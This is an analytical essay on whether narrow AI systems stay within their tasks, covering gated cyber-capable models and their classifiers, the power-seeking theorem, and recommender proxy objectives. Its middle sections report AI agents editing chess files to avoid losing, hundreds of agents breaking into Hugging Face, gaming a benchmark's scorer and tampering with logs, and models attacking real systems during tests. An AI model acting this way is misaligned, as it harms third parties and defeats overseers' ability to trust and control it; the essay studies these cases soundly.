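A seven-month lead also limits what restricting one model can achieve. If the trend continued, other developers would have models with similar skills within about a year. The restriction could give defenders a head start, but it couldn't permanently keep the capability from attackers.

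### One model with two sets of rules

Two months later, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes two products built on the same underlying model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anyone could use Fable 5, but separate programs called classifiers checked each request and passed the risky ones to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. They did this in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

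Mythos 5 and Fable 5 make a useful comparison because they share the same underlying model and differ only in their safeguards. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced people who intended harm. Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on hacking tasks because the classifiers kept sending those tasks to Opus 4.8. So Anthropic reduced the danger without changing what the model knew or what it had learned to pursue.

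The classifiers involve a judgement about what is harmful, but a much smaller one than value alignment requires. People at Anthropic decided which topics were too risky, and the classifiers check for those topics. Designing them doesn't require an account of what makes a life go well, though they do have to withstand people who try to get round them.

In mid-June the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model because it feared that hostile users could "jailbreak" them, meaning get past their safeguards. The ban would also have covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company suspended access for everyone (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

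Fable 5 returned about two weeks later with a new classifier. The classifier blocked the technique behind the ban in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). That is a good result against one known technique, but an attacker can try many times. If a classifier missed 0.5% of attempts, 1,000 attempts would produce five successes on average, unless the company noticed and closed the account. We also can't infer much from the 99% figure about how well the classifier would block techniques that nobody has discovered yet.

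Broad blocking also hinders honest users, because the people most likely to trigger the safeguards are often those with the best reasons to ask. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* calls the blocks "intentionally broad". They cover a large share of dual-use questions in biology, including drug design, and the page advises professional biologists not to rely on the model.

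Anthropic has since narrowed the blocks. In August it cut biology blocks by about 85% while still barring work in fields such as virology and toxicology (Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Fable 5.2, released in November, produced about 55% fewer blocks than version 5.1 in early tests, and Anthropic considers the new version's safeguards equally robust (Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Organisations that need the unrestricted skills can apply for Mythos through programmes that verify their identity.

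### The attack on HAWK

Skill at breaking systems can also protect people. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message, designed to withstand future quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview found a much better attack on it in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher who supervised the work was not an expert in that kind of cryptography.

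HAWK's security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier work had proved that a certain kind of hidden symmetry in the lattice would make an attack possible if anyone could find one efficiently, and Mythos Preview found one. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected work needed to recover a secret key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to break, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to give the protection its designers had intended, which would remove much of its appeal.

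Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July. The designers confirmed it and withdrew the scheme the next day, according to The Hacker News (2026). Leiden University, which employs some of the designers, describes the finding in *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) as both a sign of AI's promise and a warning about how hard it is to keep digital security up to date.

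Nobody was using HAWK yet, so the discovery harmed no one and helped prevent a weak scheme from becoming a standard. A hostile government that made the same discovery could have kept quiet, waited for people to adopt HAWK and then forged their signatures. The mathematics would have been the same in both cases, which strongly supports the view that the user's intentions matter more than the system's objective.

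But HAWK was an unusually easy case for defenders. A standards competition exists to expose weaknesses early, and withdrawing HAWK solved the problem. Software that people already use is much harder to fix, and an attacker may need only one unpatched flaw. By late May, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic's May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that progress now depended on how fast people could verify, disclose and patch them.

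### Access, screening and resilience

If the danger comes from users, the natural remedies are outside the system's objective. The first is to control who can use a capability. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, calls Glasswing a "differential access program" because it gives defenders a capability that others can't yet get. In June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations, which had to meet its security requirements (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026), and in October it introduced three levels of access for verified security professionals.

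Screening checks what people ask for, such as an exploit from a language model or a piece of DNA from a laboratory supplier. Resilience means limiting the damage when both of these fail. For software, it mostly means patching faster. Epoch AI thinks wide access to skills like Mythos's would otherwise lead to many more successful attacks.

These measures suit purpose-built systems especially well. Nobody can train a toxicity predictor to recognise a poisoner, and it has no way to collect information about a user's purpose. But its owner can decide who gets an account, and a chemical supplier can ask why a customer wants a particular substance.

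### What open release removes

Access rules work only while the developer keeps control of the model. Some developers publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what it does. The developer can't recall them after that, and anyone can run a copy on their own computer without the developer's classifiers or identity checks, or train it further for a new purpose.

Ekins and his colleagues noted that the generator in their 2022 study was built on, and similar to, readily available open-source software, so restricting access to one company's program would have achieved little. For hacking, Epoch AI cites a claim by the start-up AISLE that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. This is limited evidence, because recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program and then writing an exploit. But it suggests that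 restricting the best model leaves some of the relevant skill freely available.

Developers could try to remove dangerous knowledge from the training data before they publish a model. This is more plausible for virology than for hacking, since finding flaws in code is closely related to writing good code. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking skill to the model's general strength in coding and reasoning.

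Open release also helps defenders. A volunteer who maintains free software may not qualify for a company's verification programme, but could use an open model to check the code. Open release also leaves some protections in place. A DNA supplier can still refuse an order, whichever model designed the sequence, and a patched flaw stays patched. Open release therefore strengthens the case for resilience, which doesn't depend on knowing who has the model.

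All these remedies assume that the person with access decides what the system does. That assumption is safe for a toxicity predictor but less safe for a model that can break into computers by itself, since some AI agents have already gone beyond their tasks. Checking a user's identity does not protect against actions the user never requested.

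## Can the system know about and act on anything beyond its task?

An AI agent can go beyond its task only if it has some information about the world outside the task and some way to affect that world. Omohundro's chess robot has both, because it knows that people can unplug it and it can try to stop them, while Stockfish has neither. Broersen and Drexler could therefore accept everything Omohundro wrote about the robot and still deny that it applies to Stockfish. Whether it applies to a real narrow system depends largely on which of the two that system resembles.

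### What the power-seeking theorem covers

Omohundro reasoned about one robot with one goal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves that in many environments where shutdown is possible, most goals make it optimal for an agent to avoid shutdown.

The model is a Markov decision process, which lists the environment's possible states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each other state. A reward function gives every state a number, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible. The main theorem concerns agents that maximise their average reward over an endless future, so the only states that matter are those where they end up.

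Suppose a robot stands at a fork. One path leads to a state in which the robot is off for good. The other leads through a corridor to rooms A, B and C, and the robot must pick one and stay there. That makes four possible endings. If we draw a reward for each ending at random, without favouring any of them, the highest reward is equally likely to land on each:

P(the best ending is not shutdown) = 1 − 1/4 = 3/4

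Three times in four, then, the robot does best by avoiding shutdown. This is because three of the four possible endings are states other than "off", not because anyone gave it a wish to survive.

Turner and colleagues don't need random draws to prove their result. They take a reward function that favours shutdown and swap the rewards around:

| Off | Room A | Room B | Room C | Best ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
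| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | Off |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | Room A |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | Room B |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | Room C |

These four numbers have 24 possible arrangements. Shutdown is best in 6 of them, and a room is best in the other 18. With 1,000 endings instead of four, shutdown would be best in only one arrangement in a thousand.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure it for a state s, they work out the best total reward an agent could get from there, V\*(s), subtract the reward for s itself, R(s), and average the result over many reward functions:

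POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

Here γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to each step relative to the one before. The fraction in front keeps totals from growing very large over long futures. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the "off" state has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. The corridor has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws. The robot has more power in the corridor because it can still choose a room.

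The tendency to avoid shutdown depends on how far ahead the agent looks. If the robot cared only about its next step, it would compare the reward for being off with the reward for standing in the corridor. Each would be higher half the time, so the robot would no longer tend to avoid shutdown. This agrees with Drexler's claim that a task with a short time limit gives a system no reason to secure its own future.

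### Objections to the theorem

Turner and colleagues wrote partly in response to sceptics, including Yann LeCun and the psychologist Steven Pinker, whom they cite as suggesting that fears of power-seeking machines may come from treating machines as human. The theorem is a good answer to this objection because it involves no human-like instincts, but it leaves other objections open.

Developers don't choose reward functions at random. A developer who gave the "off" state a reward of 1 and every room a reward of 0 would get a robot that switched itself off, and the theorem would still be true. Turner and colleagues concede that some arrangements of rewards may be more likely in practice than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good one, but they reply that good ones may be hard to find. That is plausible for a robot that can move freely around a city, but the count of 18 to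 6 doesn't establish it.

The theorem also applies only to optimal policies, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments. Stockfish, for example, beats every human without playing perfect chess. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to hold for learned systems, but they leave the proof to future work.

Power-seeking, as they define it, isn't always harmful either. By similar reasoning, an optimal robot crossing a room tends not to smash a vase immediately, because a broken vase leaves it with fewer options. They also describe an environment in which gaining power is a detour that most reward functions don't justify, and they say nobody yet understands formally when a power-seeking agent would take power from others.

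### When the model has no off switch

The theorem's most important limit for narrow systems is that it covers only the states in the model. If we remove the "off" state from the example, the robot chooses among three rooms, and each is best one time in three. We can still prove that it tends not to settle in any particular room, but the result no longer applies to shutdown.

Turner and colleagues apply their theorem to Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. If a ghost catches the player, the game enters a single "game over" state. A player who stays alive can still reach thousands of other outcomes, so most reward functions favour staying alive. Someone could also unplug the machine that runs the game, but the model of the game has no state for this. A perfect Pac-Man player would therefore dodge every ghost but do nothing to stop someone unplugging the machine.

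In chess, the states are positions and the endings are checkmates and draws. If the laptop running Stockfish is low on battery, the engine receives no information about it, and no legal move would charge the battery. Turner and colleagues also assume that the agent can observe the whole state of its environment, which rules out this situation. They suggest that their results mean an agent maximising average reward would generally stop people from deactivating it "if physically possible", but this isn't possible for a purpose-built chess engine.

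### Two ways of winning at chess

A language model can also play chess, but if its developers give it access to a computer, it can do more than make legal moves. In 2025, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, tested what models do with such access. They had language models play Stockfish, which is far too strong for them, and let the models access files on the computer that ran the game.

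*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) reports that in a substantial fraction of trials, OpenAI's o1-preview and o3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 edited the game's state or other files instead of accepting defeat. These are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which don't do this by default, attempted similar workarounds only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work.

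Stockfish can't do anything similar, however badly it is losing. The language models were much weaker at chess but had a wider action space and used it. This supports Broersen's view that the danger comes from letting a program search outside the game. It also supports Omohundro's prediction that a system with a goal will use whatever means it has, including means its designers would forbid.

The effect of the hint is harder to interpret, because a model told that normal play won't work could reasonably take this as an invitation to try something else. The cases without a hint are therefore better evidence. Even though the researchers got the win they asked for in those cases, editing the position fails at task alignment, because someone who asks a program to beat Stockfish almost always wants a game of chess.

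A stronger objection is that the chess experiment forces models to choose between honesty and success. *Explanatory Engagement* presents this as the main difference from its own design, in which the two don't conflict. A model that can't win fairly has to lose or cheat, so the rate of cheating in the chess study doesn't measure how often models cheat at tasks they can do. The study also isn't evidence of self-protection, because the models interfered with the game, not with anyone's ability to switch them off.

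Later work suggests that the behaviour isn't limited to chess. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tests for specification gaming, which means satisfying the wording or scoring of a task while defeating its purpose, and reports it in reasoning models from all the frontier AI companies. Using reinforcement learning to train models to reason increased it substantially, and so did letting them reason for longer. Standard measures applied while a model is in use reduced it but didn't eliminate it.

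The finding about longer reasoning qualifies Broersen's argument that more computing doesn't add moves to a program's list. A language model with access to a computer can already take a huge range of actions, and with more time to reason it is more likely to find one its users never considered.

Access doesn't make cheating inevitable, though. In most of the test environments, at least one model rarely used exploits. Models with the same opportunities behaved differently, so training must matter as well as the action space.

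### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the chess study, the models stayed on a computer that researchers had given them. In July 2026, however, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI had assigned them exercises from ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, and each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment.

METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI risks, sent three people to OpenAI to investigate. One of them, Greenblatt (2026), reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked across the benchmark. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. noze's *The METR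 investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* adds that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. At least one agent called the activity malicious and refused to join.

OpenAI first reported that the agents were trying to steal the benchmark's solutions, according to the news site The Decoder. The investigators concluded, somewhat differently, that the agents' main aim was to understand how the scoring program worked. In either case, the agents were pursuing a narrow goal, a better benchmark score, and it led them into another company's computers, which had nothing to do with their assignment. Their behavior resembles that of Omohundro's robot, which robs banks because money helps it play chess.

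The case differs from his prediction in other ways. The apparent motive was to get information about the test, and the investigators' account doesn't describe agents trying to survive or gather resources for their own sake. The agents were also general models, with wide knowledge of computers and companies. The case is therefore good evidence that a narrow assignment doesn't keep a general model within bounds, but it is little evidence about systems that are built to be narrow.

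The conclusions about motive need some caution. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and noze reports that 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed, so the transcripts did not always show what the agents had done. OpenAI could also redact the report, though the investigators state in its opening text, reprinted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. Whatever their motives, hundreds of agents attacked a company that nobody had asked them to attack.

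### Claude and the open internet

Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported in July that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left a cybersecurity evaluation connected to the internet. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Some of the systems it attacked were real, though it took them to be practice targets.

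The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs, and an internal research model attacked other outside systems. The models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on released products because the evaluation was meant to measure their full abilities.

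Here the models were apparently trying to complete their assigned exercises. Anthropic called their actions misaligned but narrow in scope because they kept trying to solve those exercises, except in some cases where they tried to stop the task. Unlike the OpenAI agents, the models worked alone and didn't try to hide evidence.

The network settings were not the only fault. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions while acknowledging that real harm was more likely. A false belief that it was in a simulation therefore explains only part of the behaviour. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

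These incidents show that designers can be wrong about what actions a system can take. The people who ran the evaluation believed that Claude could affect only a simulation, but one connection let it affect things outside the simulation. The same mistake would hardly matter with Stockfish, which would still return only chess moves. A purpose-built system is limited by its own inputs and outputs, whereas a general model's limits often depend on the surrounding software, which people can set up incorrectly.

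Hacking is also an unusual domain because a model that becomes superhuman at finding software flaws gets better at escaping the sandbox it is tested in. Becoming superhuman at predicting protein shapes would not help a model escape. Developers who rely on containment therefore need to consider which domains a system is good at, as well as how many.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Minsky imagined a machine that turns the Earth into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis. For decades this was a safe example because nobody could run it. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with Claude. He published the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument.

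The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the next day that the statement and proof were correct. (Mathlib is the standard library of mathematics in Lean.) Dozens of people had compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is the Riemann Hypothesis itself, not a similar statement. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) recorded that all 175,187 modules of the proof compiled without errors.

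Claude did a great deal of the work, with human help. Alpöge writes in his announcement that he guided the pair towards the right setting by analogy with a simpler problem, and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, describes the method as patient prompting of an unreleased model.

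The proof is direct evidence that this task doesn't require a planet's worth of machinery. An AI company's computers were enough, although Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out that Alpöge hasn't disclosed how much of Anthropic's computing power he used. The proof also shows that a very capable general model can work on Minsky's own problem without disaster.

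It doesn't refute his reasoning, which was about a machine whose overriding goal is a proof and which can take whatever it needs. A mathematician directed Claude's search, at a company that controlled the hardware. Nobody tested what Claude would have done with unrestricted access to more computers. A success is also a poor test, because a machine that has found its proof no longer needs the Earth's resources.

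An earlier failure is more informative. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that it had asked Claude to attempt the hypothesis and that Claude hadn't managed it. At that point, Minsky's machine would look for more computers. Claude instead improved a related result, offered to write it up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. It behaved like a system that treats a problem as an assignment it can leave unfinished. But this is only one case, and the chess and Hugging Face agents behaved differently when they faced failure, so it would be rash to assume that a general model will always stop.

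Checking the proof also bears on what counts as an action. This proof was a program that people had to run software on, so checking it carried a possible risk, even though a proof only has to be true and seems to be about the safest thing an AI system could produce. The Lean and Mathlib communities therefore ran their checks on an inert copy, out of reach of any malicious code in the original files. They had no evidence of such code, but this way they didn't have to trust whoever or whatever wrote the proof. Their precaution is a practical example of keeping a powerful system's output within its task.

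Mowshowitz also quotes a more worrying conclusion from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including the work of improving AI. If he is right, a general model's superhuman skill at mathematics is weak evidence that the model will stay narrow.

### What evidence would settle the point

Purpose-built systems almost certainly cannot know about or act on anything beyond their task. Stockfish has become much stronger at chess without gaining any information about its off switch or any means of reaching it. To overturn this conclusion, someone would have to find a system that responds to events outside its game even though its inputs and outputs are limited to the game. Bird and Layzell's radio circuit is a reason to look for such cases in physical hardware, where a system may receive more inputs than its designer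 thinks.

The question remains open for general models given narrow tasks. Researchers could test them by repeating the chess experiment and changing one condition at a time. They could limit the model to sending moves in some runs and give it access to the computer in others. They could also tell it in some runs that an operator is about to end the session, and vary whether its score depends on a single move, one game or as many wins as possible.

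Omohundro and Drexler would predict much the same results for an agent that really had its assigned goal. It would have a strong reason to interfere with the operator if its goal were to win as many games as possible, and almost none if only the next move counted. We don't know whether a general model adopts the limits of its assigned task. If interference disappeared when the researchers limited the task to one move, Drexler's approach would work for these models too. If it continued, developers could not make a model safe by writing a bounded task description, and would have to restrict its access or change its values.

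A system like MAI-DxO needs another kind of test, because it has broad knowledge but can only ask questions, order medical tests and name a disease. Researchers could tell the model inside it that the hospital will replace it if doctors reject too many of its diagnoses. If it then began to favour diagnoses that doctors readily accept over ones that fit the evidence, it would be using its few available actions to influence whether it is replaced, which is beyond its task.

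Experiments of this kind measure behaviour but don't explain its causes. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and to investigate what motives drove the agents in the most serious ones, and how training produced those motives. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming* leaves open why models cheat, because outside researchers can't see how frontier models are trained. Training may have rewarded particular exploits, which developers could find and remove, or learning to reason towards a goal may make models more inclined to use any route that works. The second explanation would be much better evidence for Omohundro's view.

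## Does the objective cover everything the system affects?

A system can stay within its task and still do harm if its actions change things that its objective doesn't include. Researchers call such changes side effects. For example, a recommender system that has data only on people's clicks can affect what they believe and whom they dislike through the way it orders posts. It can do this even though Omohundro's argument about self-protection doesn't apply to it, since it can't stop anyone from switching it off.

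### A model of omitted values

An incomplete objective causes trouble when the things it counts compete with the things it omits. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this mathematically. In the model, people value L attributes of the world, and true value rises whenever any of them rises. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. Designers can't list everything people value, so they give the system a proxy objective that counts fewer than L attributes. The system then raises the proxy step by step, as far as the limited resources allow.

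The model doesn't require the system to plan anything. The system could just adjust a ranking a little each day and keep whichever changes raise the number.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If one were still above its minimum, the system could score higher by lowering it slightly to raise an attribute that the objective includes.

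Suppose a platform's users have 100 units of time and attention to divide between watch time, w, and the rest of their wellbeing, b, such as sleep and seeing friends. True value is ln w + ln b. The natural logarithm, ln, gives diminishing returns, so an extra unit of w or b adds more value when users have less of it. The proxy includes only w.

| Watch time w (the proxy) | Wellbeing b | True value, ln w + ln b |
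|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 7.82 |
| 90 | 10 | 6.80 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.60 |
| 99.9 | 0.1 | 2.30 |

Increasing the proxy, watch time, from 50 to 90 units lowers true value by about 1.0. Increasing it from 99 to 99.9 lowers true value by about 2.3, even though the increase is much smaller. The loss has no limit, because ln b goes to negative infinity as b approaches zero.

Early results can still look good. If the platform had started with 10 units of watch time and 90 of wellbeing, true value would have been 6.80, and raising watch time would have improved it until watch time and wellbeing were equal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find a similar pattern in their own example of a recommender, whose designers count ad revenue and the quality of engagement but omit variety and community wellbeing. True value rises, levels off and then falls. It ends below its starting point whichever two of the four attributes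 the designers count.

### When the loss is unbounded

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that true value must eventually fall below any level under two conditions. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. (Formally, for every level of true value, the states that satisfy the resource limit and are at least that good form a compact set.) The second is that some omitted attribute can fall far enough.

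The harm in this example comes largely from diminishing returns. If true value were w + b, every division of the 100 units would be worth 100, and a system that pursued only watch time would do people no harm. A minimum level of wellbeing would also limit the harm. If people refused to give up their last 20 units, the system would stop at 80/20, where true value is 7.38.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth uses cases like this to argue that the theorem doesn't explain ordinary failures very well. With the floor in place, maximising watch time would leave people better off if the platform started at 10/90 (7.38, up from 6.80), but worse off if it started at 50/50. The theorem also requires that things can get worse without limit, yet a proxy can plainly do harm even when the measure of value has a worst possible score.

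Neth proposes a simpler condition, Actual Balance. It holds if some attribute omitted from the proxy is now above its minimum, and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than before. This harm is less severe than an unbounded loss, but the condition is much easier to apply to a real system. Someone who runs a recommender can ask whether users would be worse off if optimising the ranking reduced everything its objective omits to the minimum.

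Both results describe where optimisation ends up, but neither predicts how soon the harm arrives. The NeurIPS *Meta Review* (2020) of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper records a concern about how far the results apply to current real-world settings.

Designers can also change the proxy over time. At 90/10, one more unit of wellbeing is worth nine times as much as one more unit of watch time, so a designer who could see this would change the objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular updates of this kind can keep improving true value, provided the system doesn't change the world faster than people can react. Neth replies that people use proxies because they can't measure everything they value, so they often won't know which attribute now matters most. He suggests the less ambitious rule of stopping the system when things seem to be getting worse. This is sensible if the harm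 is visible and goes away when the system stops.

### Separate resources

The loss in the example comes from the shared limit. Suppose instead that w measures the quality of a chess engine's play, and that the engine uses only a fixed allowance of processor time, while people's wellbeing stays at 50 whatever the engine does. Raising w from 50 to 100 now raises true value from 7.82 to 8.52, so leaving wellbeing out of the objective no longer causes a loss.

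Stockfish can't take more electricity or more of its owner's time in order to play better, and this explains its safety better than the simplicity of its goal does. Watch time is just as simple a goal as winning at chess, but a recommender raises its score by getting more of people's attention, which they also need for everything else they do. Drexler's bounded tasks likewise depend on the system being unable to do better by taking what people need for other things.

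### Counting everything with the wrong weights

Adding wellbeing to the objective is not enough if the weights are wrong. If the designers tell the system to maximise 9 ln w + ln b, it will choose 90 units of watch time and 10 of wellbeing, which has a true value of only 6.80. With a weight of 99 on watch time, it will choose 99 units of watch time and 1 of wellbeing. Both objectives include everything people care about and increase when any of it increases.

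Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, prove a general version of this. They imagine an AI system running a restaurant, with an objective that counts both the number of meals served and how satisfied the customers are. It can buy good ingredients for a few meals or cheap ones for many. Every combination at which neither number can rise without the other falling is the maximum of some objective that counts both, including the combination with the most meals and no satisfaction at all. A system that maximizes such an objective will therefore never waste resources, but it may use them in a way that people would hate.

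The same paper gives a railway example in which the system's objective is wrong about only one outcome. Two switches at a junction allow four settings, one of which makes two trains crash. The objective scores the three safe settings exactly as the designers would, but it scores the crash highest of all. A weak optimiser would often choose a safe setting anyway, but a strong one would reliably choose the crash. For worlds that vary continuously, Cross and colleagues prove that such an objective exists for any degree of mismatch with human values, however small.

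They note that they prove only that these objectives exist. Their continuous example has a narrow spike of false value exactly where true value is lowest, and they agree that training wouldn't naturally produce it. The practical risk also depends on how many situations the system can bring about. Engineers can check all four settings of two switches, but 20 switches have more than a million settings, and a social network has far too many possible feeds for anyone to check. A small purpose-built system can therefore be safe without values of its own if people have tested everything it can do.

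The result also suggests that value alignment is not a complete remedy, because an objective that roughly covers human values can still go wrong under strong optimisation. Cross and colleagues favour designs that limit how hard a system optimises.

### What people click and what they want

Recommender systems are the main real-world test of whether a proxy omits something important. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten latest posts from accounts each user followed. They asked the users about every post and compared the two sets in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023).

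The algorithm predicted engagement, such as replies and reposts. The posts it selected expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much answers typically vary). They also expressed more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24, and left readers feeling worse about that side, by 0.17. Users liked the algorithm's political posts less than the chronological ones. Across all posts, though, they slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, so engagement has some connection to what people want.

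The mismatch was bigger in other experiments. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), people chose which values their feeds should promote, and the resulting order did not correlate with the engagement ranking. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults arranged their own feeds, which overlapped with the engagement-maximising feed even less than randomly ordered feeds did. If that result holds widely, a platform that pursues engagement is moving away from what its users say they want.

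Users' stated preferences are also a proxy. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked posts by these preferences, the feeds became less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because users saw fewer posts from the other side and less hostility towards their own. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The researchers had only about 20 posts per person to choose from, so a real platform might do better. Still, someone who thinks people should hear from their opponents would have to add that value to the objective.

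### What happens when the ranking changes

Surveys of single posts can't show whether a feed changes people in a lasting way. For *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X (formerly Twitter) to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023.

People who had been using the chronological feed became more engaged when they switched to the algorithm, and their views on policy and current events became more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, negative opinions of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, were 7.4 percentage points more common among them. Switching the algorithm off for people who already used it had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues found that this was likely because the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they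 kept following after it was off.

This is a problem for Neth's advice to stop when things get worse, because stopping may not undo the change. It also helps explain why an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, which only switched the algorithm off, found no political effects. Some uncertainty remains because people who choose a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

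The shift may not be a side effect. Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects depend on the preferences of the platform's owner, and Elon Musk already owned X in 2023. But they cite earlier work that found Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content in 2016, under different owners. Their experiment can't show how much of the effect comes from pursuing engagement.

Neither feed significantly changed people's satisfaction with their lives or their affective polarisation, which is how much they dislike the other party compared with their own. These results don't support the most alarming reading of the worked example. Engagement ranking evidently affects outcomes outside its objective, but these effects are modest, and nobody has shown that they grow without limit.

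In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tried giving social media feeds a better objective, rather than switching off the engagement algorithm. They tested this with 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 US election. A browser extension adjusted each platform's selection of posts, using one of five new methods. One method moved compassionate and well-reasoned posts up and insulting ones down. Another added news from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum.

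On average, the new rankings cut the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. The change is small, but the gap has been growing by only about 0.6 points a year. In 2025, Piccardi and colleagues had reported a similar drop of 2.1 points after changing X feeds for ten days. A platform-wide change could have a larger effect, because Stray and colleagues changed feeds only in desktop browsers, and changing everyone's feed might also change what people post.

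However, users reported slightly worse experiences, mainly when the extension added news or posts that challenged political stereotypes. The extension had no effect on wellbeing. Reducing a harm that the objective left out therefore made another outcome worse, which is the weighting problem that Cross and colleagues describe.

The experiment also shows that a developer can add a social value without rebuilding the recommender. The platforms' own systems kept their objectives and a separate program reordered the results, though someone still had to decide that reducing polarisation was worthwhile.

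### An incentive to change the users

A system that predicts people's behaviour can improve its score by making people easier to predict. Suppose a news site's recommender correctly predicts the clicks of 50 readers 90% of the time and those of another 50 readers 60% of the time, for an overall accuracy of 75%. If half of the less predictable readers leave because its recommendations annoy them, accuracy rises to 80%, although the system has become no better at predicting anyone.

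*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when a learning system improves its results by changing the situations it meets. Distributional shift is a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it meets in use, and it is auto-induced when the system itself causes the difference. The incentive to cause it may exist without affecting what the system does. For example, a system that learns only from each immediate click doesn't learn that its current choice will change its future readers.

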